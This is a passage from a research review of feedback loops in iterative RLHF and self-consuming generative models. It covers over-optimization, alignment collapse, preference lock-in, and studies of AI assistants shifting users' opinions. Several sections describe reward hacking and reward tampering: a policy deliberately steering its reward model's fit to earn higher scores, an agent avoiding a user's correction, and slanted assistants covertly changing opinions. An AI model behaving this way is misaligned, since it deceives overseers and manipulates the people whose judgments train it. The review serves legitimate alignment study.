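Wolf and colleagues tested how well retraining works against over-optimization, in which a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true reward stalls or falls. Measuring this requires knowing the true reward, so researchers often use a "gold" reward model in place of human judgments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the reward models being trained, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for those smaller models to capture fully.

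In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, for which they used four seeds. The gold model never changed, so preference shift was impossible.

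Retraining greatly reduced over-optimization. In the first round, policies that moved far from the base model (a Kullback-Leibler divergence above about 200) had negative true reward. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base model each time kept a positive true reward even at that distance. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after four rounds with every method.

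Pooling could help by adding data or by mixing responses from different policies. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample drawn from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data. This did only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data. The damping in the table above may therefore have contributed only a little here. Pooling also makes each reward model take longer to train than the last.

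Restarting the policy each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model was not enough to repair a policy that had over-optimized an earlier one, partly because the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a point between the old policy and the one it had started from gave steady improvement, but didn't rescue the worst runs.

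These models are tiny by current standards, and the judge was perfectly consistent. The experiment is good evidence that retraining can reduce over-optimization under favourable conditions. Four rounds are too few to show whether the process converges.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

The 2020 convergence theorem generally does not apply here. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy optimization usually violates the theorem's sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy.

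*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) traces such jumps to ties. When two responses have almost the same reward, a tiny change can reverse their order, and a policy that only maximizes reward switches completely. For example, if response A scores 0.01 more than B before retraining and 0.01 less afterward, a policy without a penalty goes from always writing A to always writing B. The switch is harmless if people also find the two equally good, but it does damage if the tie comes from something the reward model doesn't detect, such as a false claim in B.

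Xu proves that a bonus for randomness restores continuity, and a penalty for leaving the base model works in a similar way. If the base model writes A and B equally often and the penalty weight τ is 1, the share of A falls only from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent. But Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, at which the best policy would still switch almost completely from A to B, although real training may stop before reaching it. So a penalty can formally satisfy the sensitivity condition while leaving ε far too large for the theorem.

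There may also be no reward function to converge to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, with fixed preferences that need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer C to A, no set of rewards can express their preferences. With these preferences and a fixed reference model, if every comparison uses the current policy's responses, the paper's condition implies that the policy circles around an even split without settling whenever the penalty weight is below about 0.17. If half of the responses come from a fixed source, the condition implies this only below about 0.09. Another theorem in the paper guarantees convergence from any starting policy when the weight is above 0.26 in the first case and 0.13 in the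 second.

Even when preferences are consistent, the policy can end up always giving the most popular response if the developer replaces the reference model with the latest policy each round. The penalty then no longer keeps the policy near the original model. In the example with A and B, with τ = 1, each round triples the odds of A, so its share goes from 50 per cent to 75, 90, 96 and 99, although only 75 per cent of people prefer it. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a strong form of consistency, their method also ends up always giving the most popular response. Reference data cannot prevent this if the developer keeps updating the reference model to match the policy.

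They simulated both effects with preferences built from human ratings of responses. The evidence for cycles is weaker because they compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and brevity for another, which can itself create cycles.

### A policy that leads and a reward model that follows

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, look at the same loop from the policy's side. They treat it as a Stackelberg game in which the policy moves first and the reward model follows by fitting the policy's responses. Let J(π, θ) be the average score of policy π under reward model θ, minus the penalty, and let θ\*(π) be the reward model fitted to the responses of π. The full slope of the policy's objective is then

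dJ/dπ = ∂J/∂π + (∂J/∂θ)(dθ\*/dπ).

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term, because it measures how the policy's responses affect its future score by changing the reward model's parameters. Unlike the steering of people described earlier, parameter steering doesn't involve a change in what people want.

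Standard training omits the second term, just as ordinary retraining omits one of the two terms in the gradient of the performative risk. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can lead to what they call alignment collapse. The policy shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has shifted towards responses that benefit from another.

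A one-dimensional version of their toy problem makes the difference concrete. A response is a number y with true utility

U(y) = 10 exp(−0.3(y − 3.46)²),

which is highest, at 10, when y = 3.46. The reward model is wy, and the policy maximizes wy − 0.1y², so it chooses y = 5w. The reward model learns only the true utility of the response it sees, so the fitted w is U(y)/y. If w starts low and changes in small steps, the process settles at y = 4.99. The reward model then predicts a utility of 4.98, which is exactly right, and neither side changes any further. But the policy has only half the utility it could have had. The reward model is a line through zero, so it gives smaller values of y a lower score, although people would like them much better. Gauthier and colleagues prove that a version of this overshooting occurs in any number of dimensions, under some conditions on the constants.

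Retraining sets w = U(y)/y, so the policy's score, wy, becomes U(y). A policy that accounts for this would maximize U(y) − 0.1y², which gives y = 3.35 and a utility of 9.96. At the stable point, y = 4.99, the usual gradient is zero but the steering term is about −5.6, so this policy would reduce y, moving back towards what people want. In performative reinforcement learning terms, the short-sighted policy is stable and the foresighted one is optimal.

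The result holds more generally when the reward model predicts utilities by least squares and includes an adjustable constant. The errors of such a fit average zero on its training data. If the reward model is refitted to a policy's responses, its predictions for them therefore have the same average as their true utilities, even if each prediction is wrong. When the policy's training accounts for this refit, the policy can't gain from being overrated.

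### The sign of the correction

The exact formula adds the steering term to the reward, so the policy gains from anything that raises its future score, even if it makes the reward model less accurate. Gauthier and colleagues note that this term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them.

The correction becomes a safeguard because of what retraining does. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by

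−(r − U)‖∇r‖²,

where r is the response's current score, U its true utility, and ‖∇r‖² the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. Training on a response moves r towards U. If r is 8 and U is 5, retraining will lower the score, so the correction is negative. If r is 3 and U is 5, it is positive. A foresighted policy avoids overrated responses because people's true judgments are about to bring their scores down.

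This formula also gives the policy information about the true utility that standard training lacks. If γ is the weight of the correction and g = γ‖∇r‖², the corrected score is (1 − g)r + gU, where r is the reward model's score and U is the true utility. In the full toy experiment, γ is 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² is 12 at the ideal response, so g is 1.2 and the corrected score there is 1.2U − 0.2r. Because this score depends mostly on the true utility and gives the reward model's score a small negative weight, it is unsurprising that the policy finds the ideal response.

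When nobody can supply U, Gauthier and colleagues use a lookahead version, which estimates the error from the reward model's last two updates. If a response's score has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it.

### From toy problems to Llama

In the full toy experiment, responses have 50 dimensions, only three of which matter to people. Over 300 rounds, the policy under standard training used the irrelevant dimensions more and more, and its true utility fell. The corrected policy ended close to the ideal.

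A second experiment used ten dimensions and a small neural network as the reward model, with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent responses. Standard training again drifted away from the best response, while the corrected policy reached it. Simpler remedies also worked. Standard training largely avoided collapse when each layer had 256 units, and it approached the best response when the reward model kept training on all past data. Storing 500 responses instead of 50 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also got better results with larger reward models and pooled data. These findings suggest that collapse depends as much on a reward model that is too small or isn't trained on older data as on a short-sighted policy.

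The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. In the neural-network experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they examined, but the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction that uses second derivatives.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. The reward model was then trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

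| Correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true utility | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is clear, but that policy had access to the simulated true utility when choosing responses. The lookahead result is a fairer test of foresight, but the evidence is much weaker. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each method also had only one training run, so the test covers variation between questions but not between runs.

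The "true utility" in this experiment measured the probability that the frozen Llama model assigned to a response, which is a poor stand-in for human preferences. The correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to the original model. Some of the corrected policy's answers were refusals, such as declining to say how much of the brain people use, which can be better than a confident falsehood but still not useful.

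### Why foresight is safe here and dangerous elsewhere

The work on hidden incentives treats a learner that anticipates its effect on later data as a risk. *MONA* (2025) treats multi-step reward hacking as a similar risk. It trains agents to maximize only their immediate reward, which includes an overseer's approval of each action. This prevented multi-step hacking in a simulated loan task, but the hacking returned when the approval came from running a fixed policy forward and scoring the resulting loan decision.

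*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that moves objects to a goal. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and a user will correct this if the agent passes by. If the agent plans by its current reward function and foresees that the correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead ignores future changes to its reward function, it passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

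In the game of Gauthier and colleagues, the policy cannot avoid the user's judgment, because every response that earns a score also goes into the reward model's training data with a label that reflects its true utility. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and finds a banker's rewards easier to earn. If the parents always agree, the answer doesn't depend on whom the child asks, but a child who knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

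The policy can't control true utility in this sense, but it can control the fitted reward model, because different responses lead to different fits. A policy that plans over several rounds could exploit this. In the example of detailed responses with τ = 1, where the first reward model has a slope of 2, suppose the policy maximizes its total score over two rounds, net of the penalty. If it stays at the best centre, 0.667, its total is 1.3. If it first writes terse responses centred on −1, it scores −2.5 in that round, but the reward model fitted to people's comparisons of those responses has a slope of 4. In the second round the policy moves to 4 and scores 8, for a total of 5.5. The true reward of its second-round responses averages −9, the same as in the second round of short-sighted retraining, compared with −0.1 at the best centre.

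In this example, people judged every pair honestly and their preferences never changed. Foresight failed because the second round's score came from a reward model fitted to the first round's responses. The favourable result therefore requires both a fixed true utility and a reward model that has already been refitted to the responses it scores.

The result depends just as much on the utility being fixed. If reading response y changed people's judgment of it from U(y) to V(y), the refitted reward model in the one-dimensional game would output V(y). The foresighted policy would then maximize V(y) − 0.1y², so it would be rewarded for any rise in ratings that it had caused. The correction would become −(r − V)‖∇r‖², which adds a bonus for a response that people have only just come to like.

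Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. No policy can change how preferences develop when U is fixed, but with V, the steering term that made the policy better aligned could create this incentive.

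## What happens when people's preferences shift as well?

If using a model changes how people judge the same responses, the deployed reward model helps to produce the labels for the next one. A small invented model shows what retraining does then. Every comparison is between a response in style A and one in style B, so there is no response shift and only people's judgments can change. Let r be the deployed reward model's gap between the two styles, the reward of A minus the reward of B. People choose A with log-odds

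s + b·r.

Here s is again the stable signal and b the feedback coefficient. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to many new comparisons gives

r_next = s + b·r.

The retraining rule is the same as for loan defaults and watch times, and its stable point is s/(1 − b). With s = 0.2, 55 per cent of people prefer A if nothing influences them. The table starts from r = 0.

| b | People choosing A in the tenth round | People choosing A at the stable point |
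|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | no stable point |
| 1.2 | 99% | retraining moves away from it |

When b = 1, the gap grows by 0.2 every round, and by the 25th round 99 per cent choose A. When b is larger than 1, the starting point can decide which style wins. With b = 1.2, the formula gives a stable gap of −1, which retraining leaves unchanged, but a gap on either side of −1 moves further away with each round. If the first reward model came from an unusual group of raters and had a gap below −1, retraining would continue to shift preferences until nearly everyone chose B, even though people left to themselves lean towards A.

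### A perfect score on fresh comparisons

Suppose b = 0.9 and retraining has reached the stable gap of 2. The developer tests the reward model on thousands of fresh comparisons. It predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose A, and 88 per cent do. The test finds no error, yet 1.8 of the 2 units of log-odds come from the model's own influence. The data would be exactly the same if people had s = 2 and ignored the model completely.

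An earlier test could have detected the influence. The first reward model has a gap of 0.2 and predicts that 55 per cent of people will choose A, but once people have reacted to it, 59 per cent do. With 1,000 comparisons the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the developer would probably notice the difference. Developers usually respond to such an error by retraining, which eventually removes the error but increases the influence.

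Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a related result about medical predictions that decide who gets treatment. If a model is calibrated both on the old data and after deployment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to reward models. A reward model that fits people's judgments before deployment has r = s, and one that fits them afterwards has r = s + b·r. A model can do both only if b·r = 0, which means it has had no influence on this comparison.

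The stable model would therefore fail on the old comparisons, where it predicts that 88 per cent chose A but 55 per cent did. Ordinary drift in taste could produce the same mismatch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized trial for hospitals in which only some caregivers have access to the model. If a similar trial with a language model found that 88 per cent of users and 55 per cent of non-users choose A, the log-odds would differ by 1.8, and dividing that difference by the gap of 2 would give b = 0.9.

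### The lowest loss is at unanimity

Retraining at b = 0.5 does little harm, since it turns 55 per cent into 60, but minimizing the performative risk does more. Reward models usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. The next table shows this loss after people have reacted, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.5.

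| Reward gap r | Model's prediction for A | People choosing A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| −4 | 2% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 0.4 (stable) | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 0.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.05 |

For a large positive gap r, the loss is about r·exp(−(s + b·r)). Each person who still chooses B adds about r to the loss, but the number of such people falls exponentially as r grows. The loss therefore approaches zero, and no finite gap is optimal. The loss also approaches zero for large negative gaps. It is 0.0007 at a gap of 20 and 0.0011 at −20, so the loss is small when nearly everyone chooses the same option, and people's original preference for A makes almost no difference.

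The side a learner ends up on depends mostly on where it starts. The loss has a peak of about 0.75 near r = −1.65. A developer who reduced the performative risk in small steps, starting below that value of r, would push people towards B. Ordinary retraining does not have this tendency. From r = 4, it would go to 2.2, then 1.3, and eventually back to 0.4.

### People read responses, not rewards

One objection to this model is that it puts no limit on how much the language model can influence people's preferences. People see the language model's responses, not the reward gap, and at most 100 per cent of those responses can be in style A.

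Suppose, then, that people react to the mix of styles they read. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the penalty weight is τ, the best policy writes A with log-odds r/τ. Let people's own log-odds be s plus the share of A in what they read minus the share of B, so that reading can move them by at most 1. The retraining rule becomes

r_next = s + tanh(r/(2τ)).

With s = 0.2, retraining now never leads to unanimity. At τ = 1 it settles with 60 per cent of people choosing A, and at τ = 0.5 with 72 per cent. At τ = 0.25 the result depends on the first reward model's gap. If the gap is above −0.23, 77 per cent end up choosing A, and if it is below, 34 per cent do.

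Near r = 0, this rule has a feedback coefficient of 1/(2τ). People are equally impressionable in all three cases, but the developer lets the policy move towards the higher-reward style by different amounts, so b depends on the developer's choices as well as on people. A developer who lowers the penalty to get more reward also strengthens the feedback.

### A threshold for beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar threshold for beliefs about a fact. In its model, a group of people and one language model estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. The language model gives weight λ₁ to each person's belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the language model's belief. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, so when a person's earlier opinion comes back through the language model, the person counts it again.

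With N − 1 people, each trip around this loop multiplies the recycled evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is at most 1, everybody's belief converges to the truth. If it is larger than 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes certain of a false value. In simulations with a product of 0.9, beliefs converged to the truth, and with 1.1 all 15 runs ended at a wrong value. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both above about 0.1.

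This threshold resembles b = 1, above which people's preferences become extreme. In the belief model, however, confidence grows without limit even though the final estimate may be moderate. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight in a bigger crowd, so a model with millions of users does not automatically cross the threshold. Their result depends on both sides failing to correct for the loop. Developers fail to correct for it if they treat preference data as independent of the model the raters have been using.

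### Training on what users pick

A feedback loop can also form without a reward model. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user four candidates, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in public datasets that developers can use to train new models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), assuming that preferences never change. Each round, users see K outputs of the current model and choose one with probability proportional to exp(reward). The next model reproduces the distribution of their picks.

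If K is very large, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of every output by exp(reward) and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds the combined factor is exp(t·reward), the same as one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. Retraining on the outputs people pick is therefore equivalent to optimizing the reward with a penalty that shrinks each round. Ferbach and colleagues proved that for any K of at least 2, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward.

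The same thing happens when a developer replaces the reference model with the latest policy every round, even if only a small majority prefers one option. If 55 per cent of people prefer A and the model starts by writing A half the time, with large K it writes A 88 per cent of the time after ten rounds, even though nobody's preferences have changed. We therefore cannot tell from the output alone whether a model has changed people's preferences or only followed a slight majority.

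Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The simulated users' reward for an image was five times the probability an image classifier gave that it showed an airplane. Within ten rounds of retraining only on the images these users picked, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The proportions of the classes also became uneven in that run, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

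Adding reference data limits the drift. If people choose among K candidates and their picks make up less than 1/K of each training set, no output's frequency can exceed a fixed multiple of its frequency in the reference data. With four candidates and a fifth of the data from picks, that multiple is 4. This assumes that all picks reflect the same preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that reference data alone may not keep a model aligned if some people deliberately pick against what other users want.

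### When output and taste move together

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' preferences change as well. Each item x has a unit vector of features φ(x), and the users share a preference vector w. The reward of an item is w·φ(x), which is highest when φ(x) points in the same direction as w. Users choose an item with probability proportional to exp(c·reward), where c sets how strongly they favor items with higher reward.

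Each round has two steps. If picks make up a share g of the training data and reference data the rest, the new model produces item x with probability

p_next(x) = (1 − g)·p_ref(x) + g·p(x)·H(x).

Here H(x) measures how much picking favours x. For large K it is exp(c·w·φ(x)) divided by the average of that quantity over the model's current output. Then the users' preference moves a fraction δ of the way towards the average features of what the new model produces:

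w_next = (1 − δ)·w + δ·(average of φ over the new output).

When g = 1, all the training data are picks, and the pair of equations has a separate equilibrium for every item, in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences match its features exactly. Wei and colleagues proved that the model and the users converge to one of these equilibria if they start close enough to it. This condition is strict, because even when the features don't overlap at all, the proof applies only if one item already makes up more than 87.5 per cent of the output.

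With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the model and users converge to it from any starting point. The proof shows that the update is a contraction if g is small enough. The proof of the 2020 convergence theorem also uses a contraction.

An invented example with two styles, A and B, shows what shifting preferences can add. Let c = 1 and let K be large. Users prefer A to B by 0.2, but the model at first writes A only 20 per cent of the time. All the training data are picks.

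| Drift rate δ | A's share of the output after 10 rounds | People preferring A after 10 rounds | Eventual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 55% | only A |
| 0.01 | 59% | 54% | only A |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 29% | only B |

If preferences are fixed, the style that most people prefer always becomes dominant eventually, however rare it is at first. If preferences drift quickly, users get used to B before their choices have made A common, and the majority switches to B after a single round. In the long run, the model stops writing A, even though 27 per cent of people would still choose it if they saw it.

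### What caused the lock-in on CIFAR-10?

In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 classes, with c = 5 and δ = 0.01. Each round, the generator made 10,000 images, and simulated users picked 5,000 of them. When users started with a preference for airplanes and the generator was retrained only on the images they picked, airplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent. When users started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When 90 per cent of the training data were an even mix of real images, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

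Most of these results come from single runs, but they seem repeatable. In three runs of a different image generator, each with a different random seed, between 58 and 59 per cent of the images were airplanes after ten rounds. When GPT-2, a small language model, wrote news items for users who preferred sports, more than 90 per cent of the items were about sports after ten rounds.

But shifting preferences can't have contributed much to the airplane result. At a drift rate of 0.01, the starting preference keeps 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, of its weight after 20 rounds. At the start, a user who sees an airplane and an image from another class picks the airplane 99 per cent of the time. If the output had stayed evenly mixed for all 20 rounds, that figure would have fallen only to 98 per cent. The experiment is therefore nearly the same as the one by Ferbach and colleagues, where the preference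 stayed fixed and airplanes also came to dominate the output.

Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their appendix. When they varied the share of reference data, users' preferences followed nearly the same path each time while the output differed greatly, so they attribute that difference to the training mix rather than the preferences. They also varied the drift rate δ, and airplanes took over more slowly at 0.3 than at 0.01. The output was still mixed in the early rounds, and users who quickly adapted to it became less keen on airplanes. Once airplanes were common, the same adaptation renewed users' preference for them.

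So in these runs, preference shift delayed the lock-in instead of causing it. This is consistent with the example above, where fast drift changed the winner, because drift pulls people towards whatever the model currently produces. Drift matters most when people's preferences are weak and the model's output is already lopsided. The reported runs don't test this case, because they all start with users who want a single class. The users are also simulated with formulas, and none of the δ values are based on measurements of people.

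The generator didn't follow the equations closely either. Starting from equal classes with c = 5, the formula for large K predicts 94 per cent airplanes after one round, but the real generator took many rounds to get there. One likely reason is that each round had only 1,000 training steps, which may be too few to reproduce the picks. GPT-2 departed from the theory more visibly, producing uneven output even when it trained only on a balanced mix of real news. The experiments support the general pattern of lock-in without reference data and stability with it, but not the predicted speed.

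### How much reference data is enough?

The theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if the share of picks, g, is below

1/(2e^(2c)(2 + e^(2c)) + 4c·e^(4c)).

At c = 5 this limit is about 0.00000000009, or roughly one part in ten billion, so a training set of 5,000 images could not include even one pick. The runs with 90 per cent reference data had g = 0.1, about a billion times the limit, so the theorem does not guarantee their stability. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are worst-case and that larger shares of picks can work in practice.

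A direct calculation for a simple case gives a better estimate of the real limit. The case has ten classes whose features don't overlap, an even reference mix, very large K and c = 5. Equal shares are the only equilibrium as long as picks make up less than about 43 per cent of the training data. Above that, each class also has an equilibrium in which it dominates. At g = 0.5, the dominant class makes up about half of the output, which is close to what the experiment found for airplanes with that mix. At that level, whether users end up with airplanes, cats or an even mix still depends on where they and the model started.

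The near-equal shares at g = 0.1 are also weaker evidence than they look. When 90 per cent of the training data is evenly mixed, each class makes up between 9 and 19 per cent of the output of a model that reproduces its data, whatever users prefer. And 20 rounds are too few to show that preferences converge. At δ = 0.01, the difference between people who started out wanting airplanes and people who started out wanting cats takes about 69 rounds to halve, even if both groups see the same images. The two groups therefore still wanted different things when the runs ended, although the outputs for them were similar.

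### Whose preferences does the reference data preserve?

If there is only one equilibrium, it cannot depend on what people wanted at the start. In the two-style example with c = 1, suppose half of the training data are reference texts with equal amounts of A and B. The model and the users both settle at an even split, even though 55 per cent of users originally preferred A. If the reference texts contain only 30 per cent A, the model settles at 22 per cent A, and 36 per cent of users end up preferring A. In each case, any initial preference leads to the same result, and the drift rate affects only how long it takes.

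Reference data of this kind therefore stabilize preferences by fixing part of what people see. Where preferences settle then depends on the texts the developer chooses instead of on a starting point set by chance. This may be an improvement, particularly if the alternative is a model that produces only one kind of output, but it does not restore the preferences people had before.

Wei and colleagues propose a method for designing the reference mix. It looks for the lowest-cost mix that guarantees chosen classes a minimum share of the output. With the minimum set at 8 per cent each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, the method produced a training set with 33 per cent reference data, almost all of it from those four classes. After 20 rounds, each of the four made up between 8.4 and 11.3 per cent of the output. An even mix at 50 per cent reference data cost slightly less but left all four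 below 8 per cent. The designed mix contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes had no guaranteed share. Wei and colleagues note that someone could use the same method to filter out particular content.

Reference judgments work differently from reference texts. In the first two-style model, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.9, suppose half of the comparisons come from people who don't use the language model and so still choose A 55 per cent of the time. Retraining then settles at a reward model that predicts A will be chosen 59 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of users choose A, compared with 88 per cent when all the comparisons come from users. At b = 1.2, retraining on users alone leads to near-unanimity, but with the same mix of comparisons it settles with 68 per cent of users choosing A.

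Unlike reference texts, these comparisons contain the stable signal itself. As with the bank that mixed in older records, the retrained model fits current users less well. At b = 0.9, its prediction is about four points too low for them. A developer who looked only at the error on current users would have a reason to drop the outside judgments, but dropping them would let the influence grow back.

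## How strongly do deployed models shape the judgments they are trained on?

The last section assumed values for the feedback coefficient. Its results apply to a real reward model only if using a language model changes how people judge responses, and the change lasts until the developer next collects comparisons. The change must also favour what the model already produces, because a change in the other direction would make the feedback self-defeating. Finally, the changed judgments must reach the training data.

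Wei and colleagues cite three findings to support their assumption that people's tastes drift towards a model's output: AI help changes the tone and meaning of people's writing, biased writing assistants shift people's opinions, and AI-assisted work is less varied. Only the second finding concerns a change in judgment, and it is about people's opinions of the world, not their judgments of which of two responses is better.

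### Opinions after a single session

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Writers with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of writers with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unassisted writers. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's side by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Most participants called the suggestions balanced, even when the assistant contradicted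 their own views.

Jakesch and colleagues measured people's opinions only once, soon after the task. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, on standardized testing, attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they moved even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers also recorded opinions weeks in advance and found that individuals moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions stayed the same. Warning people about the bias made no difference.

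*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a similar effect for search engines. In its experiment, 2,004 people looked at mock results pages. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none, and their attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that a biased AI can also shift perception. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the AI's answer. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched. Interacting with the AI also made their own judgments more biased.

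The evidence that one session can change people's stated opinions is strong, because the experiments are large and randomized and their results are consistent across topics and models. But they mostly test models with a deliberate slant. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86 per cent of the assistant's complete sentences argued for the assigned side. An ordinary assistant would probably have a smaller effect. Participants in these experiments also did not choose between two responses, which is the kind of judgment a reward model learns from.

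Even a modest effect of this size could determine what a model writes if it carried over to such choices, people were nearly indifferent and the penalty was small. An invented example shows how. A rise from 35 to 45 per cent adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, so the example uses the earlier model in which people react to the mix of styles they read, but reading moves their log-odds by at most 0.4 instead of 1. With s = 0.2 and a penalty weight of τ = 0.05, retraining settles in one of two places. If the first reward model's gap is above about −0.09, 65 per cent of people end up choosing style A, and the policy writes it almost all the time. If the gap is below that, 46 per cent choose A, and the policy writes it only 3 per cent of the time.

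### Does the change last?

Most studies of opinion end within minutes of the exposure, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed people for longer. British adults talked with language models instructed to argue for a political position, and rated their agreement before and after on a percentage scale. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more than reading a static message did, which implies that the conversation moved them about 10 points. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later.

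*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found less persistent effects. When the researchers contacted people again, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained. They also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers in a study of 2,888 people asked to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

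How much of a model's effect on people lasts matters most for those who use it every day, because each month's effect adds to what remains of earlier ones. Suppose a month of use moves people's judgments by 10 points, and these effects add up. If 40 per cent of the effect survives each month, the total levels off at about 17 points. If 14 per cent survives, it levels off at about 12. In both cases most of the influence comes from recent use, so it would largely fade if people stopped using the model. A temporary influence is better than a permanent change in taste, but it would still affect the comparisons a developer collects from current users.

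There is moderate evidence that some persuasion lasts for weeks, but little evidence that it lasts longer. Both persuasion studies used models to change people's minds deliberately, and the experiments on writing assistants haven't tested whether the effects last.

### Towards the model or away from it?

In all the opinion experiments, people's opinions moved towards the model's position, but their ratings of the model itself change differently. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which they made by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activations to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more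 formal.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. In the terms used here, the feedback was therefore self-defeating for people with a warm chatbot, who grew less keen on warmth, and self-fulfilling for people with a cold one, who grew more accepting of coldness. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed.

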